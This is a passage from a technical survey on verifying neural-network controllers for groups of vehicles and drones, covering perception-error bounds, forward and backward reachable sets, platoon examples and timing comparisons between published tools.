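With several small networks for each system, the trajectory limit verified 79 percent of the safe cells for an inverted pendulum, 72 percent for Mountain Car and 75 percent for a cart-pole. In the same order, the action limit verified 41, 27 and 72 percent, and conformal prediction without reachability analysis verified 66, 47 and 67 percent. At least 97.9 percent of the cells that the two new versions declared safe were also safe in simulation, meaning that all ten runs sampled from the cell succeeded.

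*Bridging Dimensions* claims in its theorems that, with a probability of 95 percent, the widened sets contain all states reachable from the whole starting region. The calibration supports only a weaker claim, about one randomly chosen start. If the two controllers differ greatly for 4 percent of starts, then in more than half of all calibrations at most two of the 60 runs begin at such a start, and those runs do not affect the limit, which is the 58th smallest difference. The widened set can then miss the states reached from those starts, even though the limit holds for 96 percent of new runs.

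The surrogates therefore differ in how well they meet the condition for a sound replacement:

| Surrogate | What it replaces | Evidence for the error limit | Does the analysis add the limit back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, quadratic or polynomial bounds | A network with known weights | Proved for all inputs in D | Yes |
| Generative adversarial network | The camera | No limit, only distances to sampled images | No |
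| World model, with or without latent variables | The camera | No limit, only average errors on test images | No |
| Imitating controller | The camera and the controller | Sampled, with 95 percent confidence for a random start | Yes |

The perception abstractions of Hsieh and colleagues fall between these cases. Their proof covers every estimate the abstraction permits, but they have only sampled evidence that the real network's estimates stay within that set.

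### The cost in the line of vehicles

Now let each follower's network differ from 0.5(gᵢ + eᵢ) by at most 0.02 m per step. If δᵢ is the difference, the correction is

uᵢ = 0.5(gᵢ + eᵢ) + δᵢ = 0.5(gᵢ + eᵢ + 2δᵢ).

Because the rule halves what it perceives, an error in the command has the same effect as a perception error twice as large. The effective perception error is therefore up to 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24 m. All the interval limits from the previous section are proportional to this error, so they grow by a fifth:

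| Follower | Limit with the exact rule (m) | Limit with the network (m) | Largest perceived gap error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The proof for follower 3 fails because 1.2 m is outside the safe band. The follower's earlier limit had no margin, so any difference would have made the proof fail. Restoring the proof without changing the network would require keeping the camera's error within 0.16 m.

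The last column is used to check the domain. If the analyst proved the limit of 0.02 m only for perceived gap errors between −1 and 1 m, followers 1 and 2 pass. Follower 3 can perceive an error of 1.4 m, which is outside that range, so the figure of 1.2 m is unsupported, and the network might respond quite differently to an error that large.

### Many copies of one network

Agents often run copies of the same network, in which case one proof of ε covers them all as long as every agent's inputs stay in D. Because δᵢ is a fixed function of what follower i perceives, two followers running the same network make the same command error when they perceive the same gap error.

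In the line of vehicles, command errors affect a later follower's gap through the difference δᵢ₋₁ − δᵢ. The limits in the table allow for a difference of 0.04 m, with one network commanding 0.02 m too much and the next 0.02 m too little. If every network commanded 0.02 m too much at every input, the errors would cancel for all followers after the first. Each gap would settle 0.04 m too short, and follower 3's limit would be 1.04 m instead of 1.2 m. Most networks' errors vary with the input, so an analyst can claim only part of this reduction. If δ changes by at most 0.05 m for each metre of perceived gap error, two followers whose inputs differ by 0.2 m have command errors within 0.01 m of each other.

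A network that fails to recognise an unusual trailer will fail in every vehicle that uses it and sees the trailer in the same way. Errors from sensor noise do not repeat across vehicles like this, because each camera has its own noise. The slack in a linear bound does not repeat either, because it comes from the calculation and is not an error that any vehicle makes. If each of three agents misses 1 percent of objects and the failures are independent, all three miss the same object once in a million cases. With identical networks and similar views, this could happen once in a hundred cases.

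A similar choice arises with the latent variables of a camera model. The cautious option is to let lighting vary separately for each agent. Using one lighting value for the whole group gives smaller sets, but it is unsound if one vehicle can enter a tunnel before the others.

Error limits estimated from a single agent's runs may not hold in a group. Suppose an analyst tests the network only in follower 1, behind a leader at constant speed. The perceived gap errors never exceed 0.44 m, and the network stays within 0.02 m of the rule. Follower 2 can perceive an error of 0.92 m, for which the rule commands 0.46 m. If the network never commands more than 0.22 m, the largest value it needed in the test, it differs from the rule by 0.24 m, which is 12 times the estimated limit. A domain check would reveal the problem if the analyst had recorded the range of the test inputs. Conformal prediction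 alone would not detect it, because its guarantee holds only for new runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs.

The trajectory bound in *Bridging Dimensions* would be especially hard to reuse in a group, because an agent's path depends on how its neighbours move. An action bound applies only to the command in a given state, so it can be reused if the calibration runs covered the states and images that occur in the group.

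Katz and colleagues trained their camera-image generator on views from a single aircraft, described by its own position and heading, so the generator has no input for a second aircraft ahead. Adding that aircraft's distance, sideways position and heading would raise the number of state variables from two to five. At 128 divisions per variable, the number of cells would rise from 16,384 to about 34 billion.

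## Computing reachable sets forward in time

With limits on each agent's perception error and on the output of its network, an analyst can compute the group's reachable sets one step at a time. Let Xᵢ be a set that contains every true state agent i can be in at the current step. The next sets take five operations:

1. For each agent, compute the perceived set Yᵢ. It contains everything the agent's sensors could report when the true states lie in Xᵢ and in the neighbours' sets, including the perception error.
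2. Confirm that Yᵢ lies in the domain where the network's bounds hold, then bound the commands the network can give for inputs in Yᵢ.
3. Put the true states, the commands and the disturbances through the equations of motion. The result is the next set, Xᵢ′.
4. Check that no unsafe state lies in the new sets or on the way to them.
5. Replace every Xᵢ with Xᵢ′ and repeat until the horizon.

If the agents exchange messages, the analyst also bounds the messages and uses those bounds in the next step, when the messages arrive. The analyst must compute every new set from the previous step's sets. Using follower 1's new set to update follower 2 would combine states from two different moments, and the result could miss states that the line can reach.

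Combining operations 2 and 3 gives smaller sets, as the example with two ReLUs showed. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) writes the dynamics and the controller as a single function, f(x, π(x)), and bounds its output directly with a successor of CROWN.

In the line of vehicles, every gap error starts at zero, so each follower perceives a gap error between −0.2 and 0.2 m and corrects by at most 0.1 m. After one step, follower 1's gap error is within 0.1 m. Follower 2's is within 0.2 m, because its own correction and follower 1's both affect it. Repeating the calculation from these ranges gives bounds of 0.15 m for follower 1 and 0.35 m for follower 2 after two steps.

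### One computation for the group or one for each agent

A joint computation puts the states of all agents in one vector and computes reachable sets for the whole group. These sets can limit combinations of variables, such as the sum of two gaps, but every calculation involves every network. Using a separate set for each agent takes much less computation, because an agent's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours, but the analysis must then allow every combination of states from the separate sets.

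Gates and colleagues compute separate sets for groups with linear dynamics and ReLU networks. They stack agent i's state and the states of its neighbours in one vector x̃ᵢ, and join the matrices that multiply these states into one matrix Ãᵢ. The equation of motion becomes

xᵢ′ = Ãᵢx̃ᵢ + Bᵢuᵢ + wᵢ,

where wᵢ is here a known outside input. The agent's own box and its neighbours' boxes together give the range of x̃ᵢ.

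In the groups Gates and colleagues study, an agent has one network for each neighbour. Each network takes the agent's own state and that neighbour's state as input, and the agent's command is the sum of the outputs. Gates and colleagues merge these networks into one that computes exactly the same command. Its first layer passes the agent's own state to each of the original networks, which stay unconnected in the hidden layers, and its last layer adds up their outputs. Two extra ReLU layers then clip the command to the physical limits of the motor or brake.

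The next step is to find the faces of the new set. A face is a limit h in a chosen direction H, written Hᵀxᵢ′ ≤ h. For example, H can pick out the speed, so that h is the highest speed the agent can reach. Let z be a long vector that contains x̃ᵢ and the output of every neuron. Gates and colleagues describe what they know about z through quadratic expressions that cannot be negative:

- a state variable x between limits l and r satisfies (x − l)(r − x) ≥ 0, and p(z) is a weighted sum of these products;
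- the ReLUs satisfy the quadratic constraints from the previous section, and q(z) is a weighted sum of those.

A semidefinite program then chooses the weights and the smallest h for which

p(z) + q(z) + 2(Hᵀxᵢ′ − h) ≤ 0  for every vector z.

In any state the agent can be in, p and q are at least zero, so the last term is at most zero and h is a valid limit. The program can enforce the inequality for all z at once because it is equivalent to a condition on the eigenvalues of one matrix.

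A case with one variable and no network shows the mechanism. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let its next value be 0.5x. With a weight of 0.5, the left side is

0.5(1 − x²) + 2(0.5x − h) = −0.5(x − 1)² + 1 − 2h.

This is never positive if h = 0.5, so the next value is at most 0.5, which is also the true maximum.

Each program yields one face of a box. A vehicle with three state variables needs a six-faced box at each step, so five vehicles over five steps require 150 programs. Programs for different vehicles at the same step are independent and can run in parallel.

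The method also covers uncertain dynamics in which the matrices Aᵢᵢ (the part of Ãᵢ that multiplies the agent's own state) and Bᵢ can each be any weighted average of two known matrices. The program must satisfy the inequality for all four combinations of the known matrices, using the same weights and the same h. Because the last term is linear in each matrix, the inequality also holds for every average. In their vehicle test, Gates and colleagues scale each matrix up or down by as much as 1 percent. This changes all entries of a matrix in proportion, so the range does not cover a slower engine, which would change only some of them.

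### Twenty-one seconds against eleven hours

The vehicle test used networks with two hidden layers of 15 neurons. Gates and colleagues trained them to imitate model predictive control, which optimises the commands for several steps ahead. Each vehicle started within 0.1 m of its intended distance and within 0.05 m/s of 20 m/s, and the target speed then dropped by 2 m/s. The plotted sets come from a line of nine vehicles over five steps of 0.1 s. For shorter lines, Gates and colleagues compared the computing time with that of an existing semidefinite method applied to the whole group:

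| Vehicles | Separate sets (s) | Joint computation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 7.04 | 75.39 |
| 3 | 11.60 | 562.94 |
| 4 | 14.17 | 3,636.62 |
| 5 | 20.82 | 41,025.05 |

The separate method took about 4 s per vehicle. The joint method took 6 to 19 times longer with each added vehicle, and more than 11 hours for five vehicles.

Gates and colleagues report that both methods gave the same bounds, as expected when both return a box after every step. Within one step, a vehicle depends only on itself and the vehicle ahead, so information about the rest of the line cannot tighten its limits. A joint method would have an advantage only if it also kept faces that involve several vehicles. The comparison therefore shows that separate computation loses no accuracy if the analyst uses boxes anyway, but it does not measure how much accuracy using boxes loses.

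Half a second is also too short to show errors building up along a line of vehicles. An error moves back by at most one vehicle per step, so an error at the first vehicle cannot reach the seventh within five steps.

A second test covered a power network with four areas in a row, each controlled to keep its frequency steady after a change in load. The areas have different dynamics, and the middle two each have two neighbours, so merging the neural networks matters there. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 10 neurons, and the reachable sets covered three steps of 1 s.

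### Adding perception error to the controller's input

Gates and colleagues assume that each network reads exact states. To allow for perception error, the analyst can add an error vector ẽᵢ to the network's input and nowhere else:

uᵢ = Πᵢ(x̃ᵢ + ẽᵢ)

xᵢ′ = Ãᵢx̃ᵢ + Bᵢuᵢ + wᵢ,

where Πᵢ is the merged network with its command limits. In the semidefinite program, ẽᵢ becomes part of z and has input constraints of its own. The first layer reads the sum x̃ᵢ + ẽᵢ, while Ãᵢ still multiplies only the true states. The argument for h does not change. Under a perception contract, the analyst computes the largest error the contract allows in the current sets, and repeats this at every step because the sets change.

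Widening the true set instead can make the result far too large or too small. Suppose follower 1 corrects a fraction K of its perceived gap error, so that g₁′ = (1 − K)g₁ − Ke₁. The correct limit is 0.2 m for any K above 0 and up to 1. An analyst who widens the range of g₁ by 0.2 m at every step, and then puts it through the loop without any error, gets

b = (1 − K)(b + 0.2).

For K = 0.1 this gives 1.8 m, nine times the correct limit. For K = 0.9 it gives about 0.02 m, which is too small, because the follower can drift almost 0.2 m from its place. At K = 0.5, the value in the running example, both calculations give 0.2 m, so a test on that example would not reveal the mistake.

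### What separate boxes lose

After the first step of the running example, the gap errors are

g₁ = −0.5e₁

g₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂.

The same error e₁ appears in both, with opposite signs. If follower 1 falls 0.1 m back from the leader, it also comes 0.1 m closer to follower 2, so follower 2's gap error cannot be positive. The separate ranges of ±0.1 and ±0.2 m leave out this link, so they include the combination g₁ = 0.1 and g₂ = 0.2 m, which no run can reach. That combination gives the limit of 0.35 m after two steps, whereas the true limit is 0.25 m.

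The sum s = g₁ + g₂ is the error in follower 2's distance from the leader. Adding the two equations of motion, and rewriting the one for g₂, gives

s′ = 0.5s + 0.5g₁ − 0.5e₂

g₂′ = 0.5s + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂.

Follower 1's perception error does not appear in the first equation because it does not affect how the leader or follower 2 moves during that step. Suppose s is within 0.4 m of zero. Follower 1's gap error is within 0.2 m, so the next s is within 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 m. The next g₂ is also within 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 m. Since s and g₂ both start at zero, follower 2's gap error never exceeds 0.4 m.

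No smaller limit is possible. If both cameras read 0.2 m too low for a long time, both gap errors approach 0.2 m. If follower 1's camera then reads 0.2 m too high, follower 1 speeds up by 0.5(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 m per step, and follower 2's gap error becomes 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4 m.

For followers further back, the analyst can add up the sizes of all past errors' contributions to the current gap error. This gives exact limits of 0.55 m for follower 3 and 0.675 m for follower 4. The separate ranges give 1.0 m and 1.4 m, as the influence matrix did earlier.

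The exact limit grows roughly with the square root of a follower's position in the line, much more slowly than the limit from the separate ranges. For the hundredth follower, the exact limit is about 4.3 m, while the separate ranges give 39.8 m. Follower 7 stays within 0.97 m, so followers 4 to 7 are safe even though the interval check is inconclusive for them. Follower 8 can reach about 1.06 m, so it and every later follower can leave the safe band.

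### Keeping relations between agents

The derivation for follower 2 needed only one extra limit, on the sum of two gaps. An analyst can add such a limit for every neighbouring pair and still compute with plain intervals:

| Method | Limits for followers 1 to 4 (m) | Last follower proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each gap error | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 | 3 |
| The same, plus a range for each sum of neighbouring gap errors | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 5 |
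| Exact limits | 0.2, 0.4, 0.55, 0.675 | 7 |

Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, automate this idea. They add auxiliary variables, each a fixed combination of the original ones, compute a range for every variable, and use the ranges to tighten one another. For example, if g₁ is at least 0.05 m and the sum of g₁ and g₂ is at most 0.1 m, then g₂ is at most 0.05 m. They prove that adding an auxiliary variable never makes the ranges produced by this tightening step wider. The computation the step requires grows with the fourth power of the number of auxiliary variables if the rest of the system stays the same.

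The method was tested on four lines of 3 to 12 vehicles that drive around an obstacle for 3 s. Plain intervals took less than 0.03 s but overlapped the obstacle, so they did not prove any line safe. With two auxiliary variables per vehicle, the method proved every line safe. It took 0.03 s for 3 vehicles, 2 s for 6, 10 s for 9 and 35 s for 12. The zonotope program CORA also proved all four lines safe, in 3 to 13 s, and was faster for 12 vehicles. The vehicles had conventional controllers instead of neural networks. Each auxiliary variable combined the position and speed of one vehicle, so this test did not use relations between vehicles, such as the sum of two gaps.

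A zonotope keeps such relations automatically. After one step of the running example, follower 1's error contributes the vector (−0.1, 0.1) to the gap errors of followers 1 and 2, and follower 2's error contributes (0, −0.1). The zonotope gives the exact limits when it has one vector for every error, but four followers add four vectors at every step, or 200 in 50 steps.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, keep the size fixed so that the calculation can run on graphics processors. They describe each state as

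c + Az ⊕ I,

where z now contains the uncertain starting values and the time, and I is an interval for everything the linear part does not capture. A second version adds a limited quadratic term. When the calculation reaches a neural network, CROWN bounds the output by linear functions of the input, so the sets remain linked to the starting values.

In one test, Shen and Chou applied this to a group of six drones, with 72 state variables in total, that fly in different directions while a spring-like force pulls each towards the group's centre. With positions and velocities uncertain by 0.05, the computed sets over 100 steps of 0.02 s were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the range covered by 100,000 simulations. Simulations can only underestimate the true range, so the computed sets were on average at most 1.37 times as wide as the true range. The computation took about as long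 as for a single drone, although memory use grows with the square of the number of state variables.

A fixed list of starting values works for uncertainty that is present at the start, but new perception error enters at every step. If that error had no variable of its own, it would have to go into the interval I, and the analysis would again lose the relation between the two gaps that the error affects.

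### Several steps at once, or smaller pieces

An analyst can also reduce the loss by joining several steps, as Cai and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* calls this symbolic analysis, in contrast to concrete analysis, which computes a box after every step. In the running example, two steps together give

g₂″ = 0.25g₂ + 0.5g₁ − 0.25e₂ − 0.5e₂′ + 0.5e₁′,

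where a double prime marks a value two steps later. The first error of follower 1 has cancelled out. If the analyst computes each box from the one two steps before, follower 2's limit falls from 0.6 to about 0.47 m. Longer blocks bring it closer to 0.4 m. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* describes the extreme case, one-shot reachability, which encodes the whole horizon at once.

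Repeated boxing can make the computed set much wider and the computation slower, even for a single machine. In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) analysed one second of motion under a controller that gives 100 commands per second. The final set was 1.21 times as wide as the initial one when they did not box the set at each command, and 105 times as wide when they did. Boxing also made the computation take 16 times as long.

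For a group, longer blocks undo part of the saving from computing each vehicle separately. Over five steps, a vehicle's final state depends on the five vehicles ahead of it. The problem then contains the vehicle's own network five times, the network of the vehicle ahead four times and so on, for a total of 15 copies. The joint computation that took Gates and colleagues more than 11 hours had only five networks in each program.

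Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces is a third remedy. It works best with strongly nonlinear networks, because narrower inputs leave fewer unstable units. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of agents. Halving each of the three starting ranges for each of five vehicles gives 2¹⁵ (32,768) pieces, which would take almost eight days on one computer at 20.82 s each.

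Splitting the initial set would not help in the running example, because that set is a single point and all the uncertainty comes from later errors. The analyst could split the error ranges instead, but halving each range for four followers over ten steps gives 2⁴⁰ combinations, more than a trillion. Splitting is more useful when one box would otherwise cover two separate groups of states, such as those on either side of an obstacle.

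### Tools for groups of vehicles and drones

Research on larger groups of agents with neural controllers is still limited. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists multi-agent systems and long horizons among the remaining challenges. Existing tools tend to handle either many agents or detailed relations between them.

*Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a Python library for groups whose agents switch between modes, such as cruising, braking and changing lanes. The user writes the decision rules as ordinary code. Verse computes a box for each agent and builds a tree of only those combinations of modes that the group can reach. If two cars detect each other and decide to change lanes at the same moment, Verse computes both orders of events.

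The 2026 article includes a direct measurement of what separate boxes lose. In a line of two to four vehicles, the leader brakes, and each following vehicle brakes when another is within 18 m ahead. Li and colleagues compared Verse with JuliaReach, a program that keeps relations between state variables:

| Vehicles | Distance proved by Verse (m) | Distance proved by JuliaReach (m) | Verse (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
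|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.13 | 11.88 | 1.84 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 7.70 | 11.90 | 6.22 | 242.6 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 11.97 | 21.50 | 446.8 |

The true smallest distance is between 11.5 and 12.9 m. Verse was 21 to 42 times faster, but the minimum distance it could prove fell by about 3.4 m with each added vehicle, because each vehicle's box includes the uncertainty in the braking time of the one ahead. If this continued, the proven distance would fall below the required 1 m with a fifth vehicle, making the check inconclusive. Li and colleagues plan to replace the boxes with star sets, which reduced the width of some sets by up to half in preliminary work.

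On a laptop, Verse checked seven cars on a five-lane road in 90 s. It took 6 s to check two drones with a neural network controller and 12 s to check three. Only one drone in each drone test reacted to the others, so these tests did not include the mutual reactions that make the two vehicles in the corridor collide.

Verse handles perception error separately from the true states. In one test, the cars misjudged one another's positions by up to 0.5 m. Verse widened the range of positions by this error only when checking whether a car might change lanes, so the error enlarged the area in which a lane change could begin but not the range of the other cars' true positions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed error range does not capture errors that vary with the state, as those of learned perception do.

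Their model also leaves out continuous coupling. Agents can influence one another only by triggering mode changes, so the model does not cover a controller that constantly adjusts to the gap ahead, as in the running example. In most of the tests, DryVR computed the sets for continuous motion by fitting bounds to simulated runs. Those proofs therefore hold only if the fitted bounds also cover runs that nobody simulated.

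A separate box for each drone is simple enough to compute in flight. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) equipped eight drones to do this. Each drone starts from its estimated position and velocity, widened by the GPS error, and computes a box that covers its motion over the next 4 s. It broadcasts this box and takes avoiding action if a box it receives overlaps its own. One check takes about half a second, most of it spent on the broadcast.

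The computed boxes depend on how much time the program has to calculate them. In one example, the boxes of two drones overlapped when the program had 1 ms, but were separate when it had 50 ms and could use smaller time steps. The motion model extrapolates from each drone's current velocity and contains no learned controller. Because the boxes do not account for a drone's reaction to its neighbours, the drones have to repeat the check continually.

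In a controller based on a graph neural network, every agent is a node, and each layer adds up information from neighbouring nodes before applying ReLUs. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding et al., 2026) extends star sets to these networks. Each set stores one table of values for the nodes and another for the connections between them, such as distances. Adding up information from neighbours is linear, so the sets represent the result exactly and keep the relations between nodes, and only the ReLUs enlarge them.

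Tumlin and colleagues tested this on networks that predict the behaviour of power grids with up to 118 nodes. The predictions do not feed back into the grid, so each test covers a single pass through the network instead of a closed loop. They describe uncertain inputs with one coefficient for each kind of measurement, so that measurement varies together at all nodes. A swarm would need a separate coefficient for each agent, because limits that assume equal errors can be wrong when the errors are independent, as in the line of vehicles.

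Their method also assumes a fixed graph, whereas agents in a swarm gain and lose neighbours as they move. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* handles uncertain connections as well as uncertain measurements, using polynomial zonotopes, which can represent non-convex sets. It too analyses the neural network in isolation. No published method appears to carry such sets through the closed loop of a swarm, where the commands at each step change both the measurements and the graph at the next step.

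## Working backward from a collision

Verification with convex forward sets can fail to prove that a good avoidance policy is safe, however tightly the analyst bounds the networks. Suppose a drone flies towards a stationary one and passes it 2 m to the left or right, depending on which side of the centre line it starts. A convex set that contains both passing positions also contains the point halfway between them, where the stationary drone is. Boxes, polytopes and zonotopes are all convex, so the check is inconclusive with any of them.

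Dividing the starting states into a left half and a right half may not be enough. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, so the positions the drone can occupy at any given time form a connected set. If no run collides, this set must curve around the obstacle, for example through positions where the drone slows down in front of it. A convex set around one half of the curve can still overlap the obstacle. The analyst then has to split the starting states into many small pieces near the dividing line, where neighbouring starts lead to opposite sides.

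Dong and colleagues demonstrated this failure with one moving agent and one stationary agent. Their convex forward sets overlapped the stationary agent, although the moving agent did not touch it in any simulated run. They then worked backward from the collision using relative backward reachability (ReBAR) and proved that the two agents never collide unless they start in a collision.

### Which states lead to a collision

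Let C be the collision set. Two sets describe the states that come just before it, and they differ in who chooses the commands:

- The backreachable set contains every state from which some allowed commands lead into C at the next step.
- The backprojection set contains every state from which the commands of the given networks lead into C at the next step, under some allowed perception error.

In the line of vehicles, suppose that the bad set for follower 1 is all gap errors below −1 m, and that a vehicle can correct by at most 1 m per step. A 1 m correction could take the follower from any gap error below zero into the bad set, so the backreachable set contains every state in which the follower is closer than intended. But the actual follower obeys g₁′ = 0.5g₁ − 0.5e₁. Even with the worst perception error, its next gap error is below −1 m only if the current one is below −1.8 m.

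Every gap error below −1.8 m is also below −1 m, so follower 1 can be in the bad set only if it was already there one step earlier. If it starts outside, it stays outside for any number of steps, whereas a forward proof over 50 steps covers only those 50. The same argument works for gap errors above 1 m.

A backprojection set has to include states from which only some errors lead to C. At a gap error of −1.9 m, follower 1 is still in the bad set one step later if its camera reads 0.2 m too high, but not if the camera reads correctly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* separates the states that may reach a set from those that must reach it. Proving that a vehicle avoids C requires an over-approximation of the states that may reach C. Proving that it reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the states that must reach the goal, meaning a computed set that lies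 inside the true one.

### One optimisation program for each face

ReBAR uses the relative position p, which is agent 2's position minus agent 1's. Two moving agents can collide anywhere on the map, so in map coordinates the backprojection set would cover the whole map. In relative coordinates, C is a fixed region around zero. In the tests on a pair of moving agents, each agent has a radius of 0.5, and C is the square in which both coordinates of p lie between −1 and 1.

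The exact backprojection set is usually too hard to compute, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon P. For each face, the analyst chooses a direction a and solves this program:

minimise a·p, subject to

- the states of all agents lie in an allowed region X;
- the next states follow from the dynamics and the networks, with every measurement within its error limit;
- the next relative position lies in C.

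If the smallest value is b, every relative position in the backprojection set satisfies a·p ≥ b. This inequality defines one face of P. The program encodes the networks' ReLUs exactly with mixed-integer constraints, so each face is as tight as its direction permits, apart from the solver's numerical tolerance. The method requires linear dynamics and networks built from ReLUs or similar piecewise linear units.

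The safety test is whether P lies inside C. Suppose it does, and the agents are apart at some step. Their relative position is outside C and therefore outside P, so the networks cannot bring them into C at the next step. The same argument applies at every later step.

P is also convex, but that doesn't cause a problem here. If the true backprojection set lies inside a convex set C, so does the smallest convex set around it. The analyst only has to include the directions of C's faces among those of P. In the forward direction, however, the computed set has to avoid the obstacle, and filling in the space between two safe paths can make the check fail.

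The proof depends on the region X, because the programs consider only states inside it. Dong and colleagues assume without proof that the agents remain in X at every step, so the guarantee holds only until the first agent leaves. A claim without a time limit requires a separate proof that the networks never steer an agent out of X.

ReBAR also checks positions only at the end of each step, which can miss a collision like the one in the corridor. In the main test, each agent moves by up to 1 in each coordinate per step, so p can change by up to 2. It could go from (1.1, 0.2) to (0.2, 1.1), both outside C. But halfway along the straight path it is (0.65, 0.65), where the agents are 0.92 apart and overlap. Enlarging C by half the longest possible move prevents such misses but makes the test harder to pass. With shorter time steps, C needs less enlargement.

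### Checking a pair in advance and in operation

The main test used the two networks trained to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, whose collisions an earlier section described. Computing P took 11.2 s on average over ten runs. P extended beyond C, so Dong and colleagues could not prove the pair safe everywhere. P enclosed every dangerous relative position found in 2 million simulations and was much smaller than the backreachable set. The part of P that no simulation reached may contain rare collisions or may only be excess from the approximation.

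When Dong and colleagues trained networks to command accelerations instead of velocities, the computation took 9.7 s. They report only one pair as proved safe in advance, the moving agent and the stationary one.

A pair that fails the test may still be safe in most positions, so ReBAR has a second check to run during operation. It describes the agents' uncertain positions by linear inequalities and tests whether any position that satisfies them lies in P. If none does, the pair cannot collide at the next step. The check is a small linear program with no neural network, and it took 1.4 ms on average. In one example, with coordinates uncertain by 1 to 2 units, it flagged a possible collision, and simulations from the same positions confirmed the danger. In another, it ruled out a collision, and none occurred in simulation.

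The method accounts for measurement error both in computing P, since the networks may act on wrong measurements, and in the check during operation, since the agents' positions are uncertain.

A warning one step ahead may come too late for any command to prevent the collision. ReBAR can look further ahead by treating P as the new collision set and computing the states that lead into it. Dong and colleagues repeated this for five steps, each of which took about as long to compute as the first. If the agents are outside all five polygons and not already in a collision, they cannot collide within five steps. But each polygon includes the surplus of the one before, so the later ones can be more conservative. If an agent overrides its network in response to a warning, the polygons no longer describe its behaviour, so the override needs its own safety argument.

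### From pairs to groups

Dong and colleagues tested groups of 2 to 10 agents whose networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons:

| Agents | Pairs | Computing P (s per pair) | Check in operation (ms per pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 201.5 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 10 | 202.0 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 28 | 251.5 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 45 | 321.7 | 1.60 |

Computing the 45 polygons for ten agents would take about four hours in sequence, or a little over five minutes in parallel with enough computers. During operation, checking all 45 pairs on one computer would take 72 ms. If each agent checked only its own nine pairs, it would need about 14 ms. This would also remove the need for a central computer, which Phillips and colleagues found too unreliable over their drones' low-power radios.

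These networks imitated a policy from earlier work and were not trained to avoid one another. The test therefore measures computing time and does not show that ReBAR can prove a group of ten collision-avoiding agents safe.

Checking pairs is still enough to verify the whole group, because any collision in a group is a collision between two of its agents. Each network in the test reads the measured states of all ten agents, so the other eight can influence how a pair moves. ReBAR accounts for this by letting the states of those eight take any value in X when it computes the pair's polygon. If the polygon for each of the 45 pairs lies inside that pair's collision set, no two agents ever collide, provided that all ten start apart and remain in X.

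This freedom makes the test conservative, as the line of vehicles shows. Follower 2's next gap error also depends on follower 1's:

g₂′ = 0.5g₂ + 0.5g₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₁.

The bad set for follower 2 is all gap errors above 1 m. If g₁ can be anywhere between −1 and 1 m, follower 2 can enter the bad set from any gap error above 0.6 m, so the test is inconclusive. But g₁ always stays between −0.2 and 0.2 m. With this limit in the program, follower 2 can enter the bad set only from gap errors above 1.4 m. Those are already in the bad set, so the test succeeds.

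An analyst can therefore tighten the program for one pair with limits already proved for another. The programs could also exclude states in which any other pair overlaps, because the step-by-step argument assumes that no pair has collided so far. But a point outside a square is beyond at least one of its four sides, and a mixed-integer program needs extra binary variables to encode this. With ten agents, each program would have up to 44 such conditions.

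### A worst-case game

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also works backward from failure, but it does not have to enclose the dangerous states in a convex shape. It gives every state a number, called its value, that measures the smallest safety margin on the way to the horizon. Let l(x) be positive in safe states and zero or negative in failure states, for example the distance between two vehicles minus the smallest distance allowed. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a version with separate time steps, which is easier to follow than the original differential equation:

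V(x, K) = l(x)

V(x, k) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′, k+1) }.

The calculation starts at the last step K and moves backward. At each step, the controller chooses the command u that maximizes the margin, and an opponent then chooses the disturbance d that minimizes it. If V is zero or negative, the opponent can force a failure. In a standard test problem with two aircraft, the opponent is the second aircraft, which tries to cause a collision.

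This game assumes the best possible commands, so it does not verify a given network, whose commands may be unsafe in a state the game counts as safe. For example, with perfect perception, the best correction of −1 m keeps follower 1 safe when it starts from any gap error down to −2 m, but its actual controller can fail below −1.8 m.

The standard game also assumes that the controller knows the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* removes both assumptions by keeping the controller fixed. Its method, RoVer-CoRe, joins the sensor, the estimator and the controller π into one system:

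ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d),

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The controller has no choice left, and the opponent chooses both the disturbance d and the perception error e. For a simple controller, the worst error follows from a formula. For a neural network, the analyst computes a range of commands at every grid point with a network verifier, then lets the opponent choose any command in that range. This is sound but more conservative, because the range can include commands that the network never gives.

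For follower 1, the margin is l = 1 − |g₁|. If its gap error is zero, the value is 1 at the horizon, then 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825 at one, two and three steps earlier. It approaches 0.8, which matches the limit of 0.2 m on the gap error. The value therefore shows both whether a state is safe and how much margin remains. Control barrier functions, another way to prove safety, require the analyst to find a suitable function first, while this calculation constructs one from l.

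### What RoVer-CoRe proved

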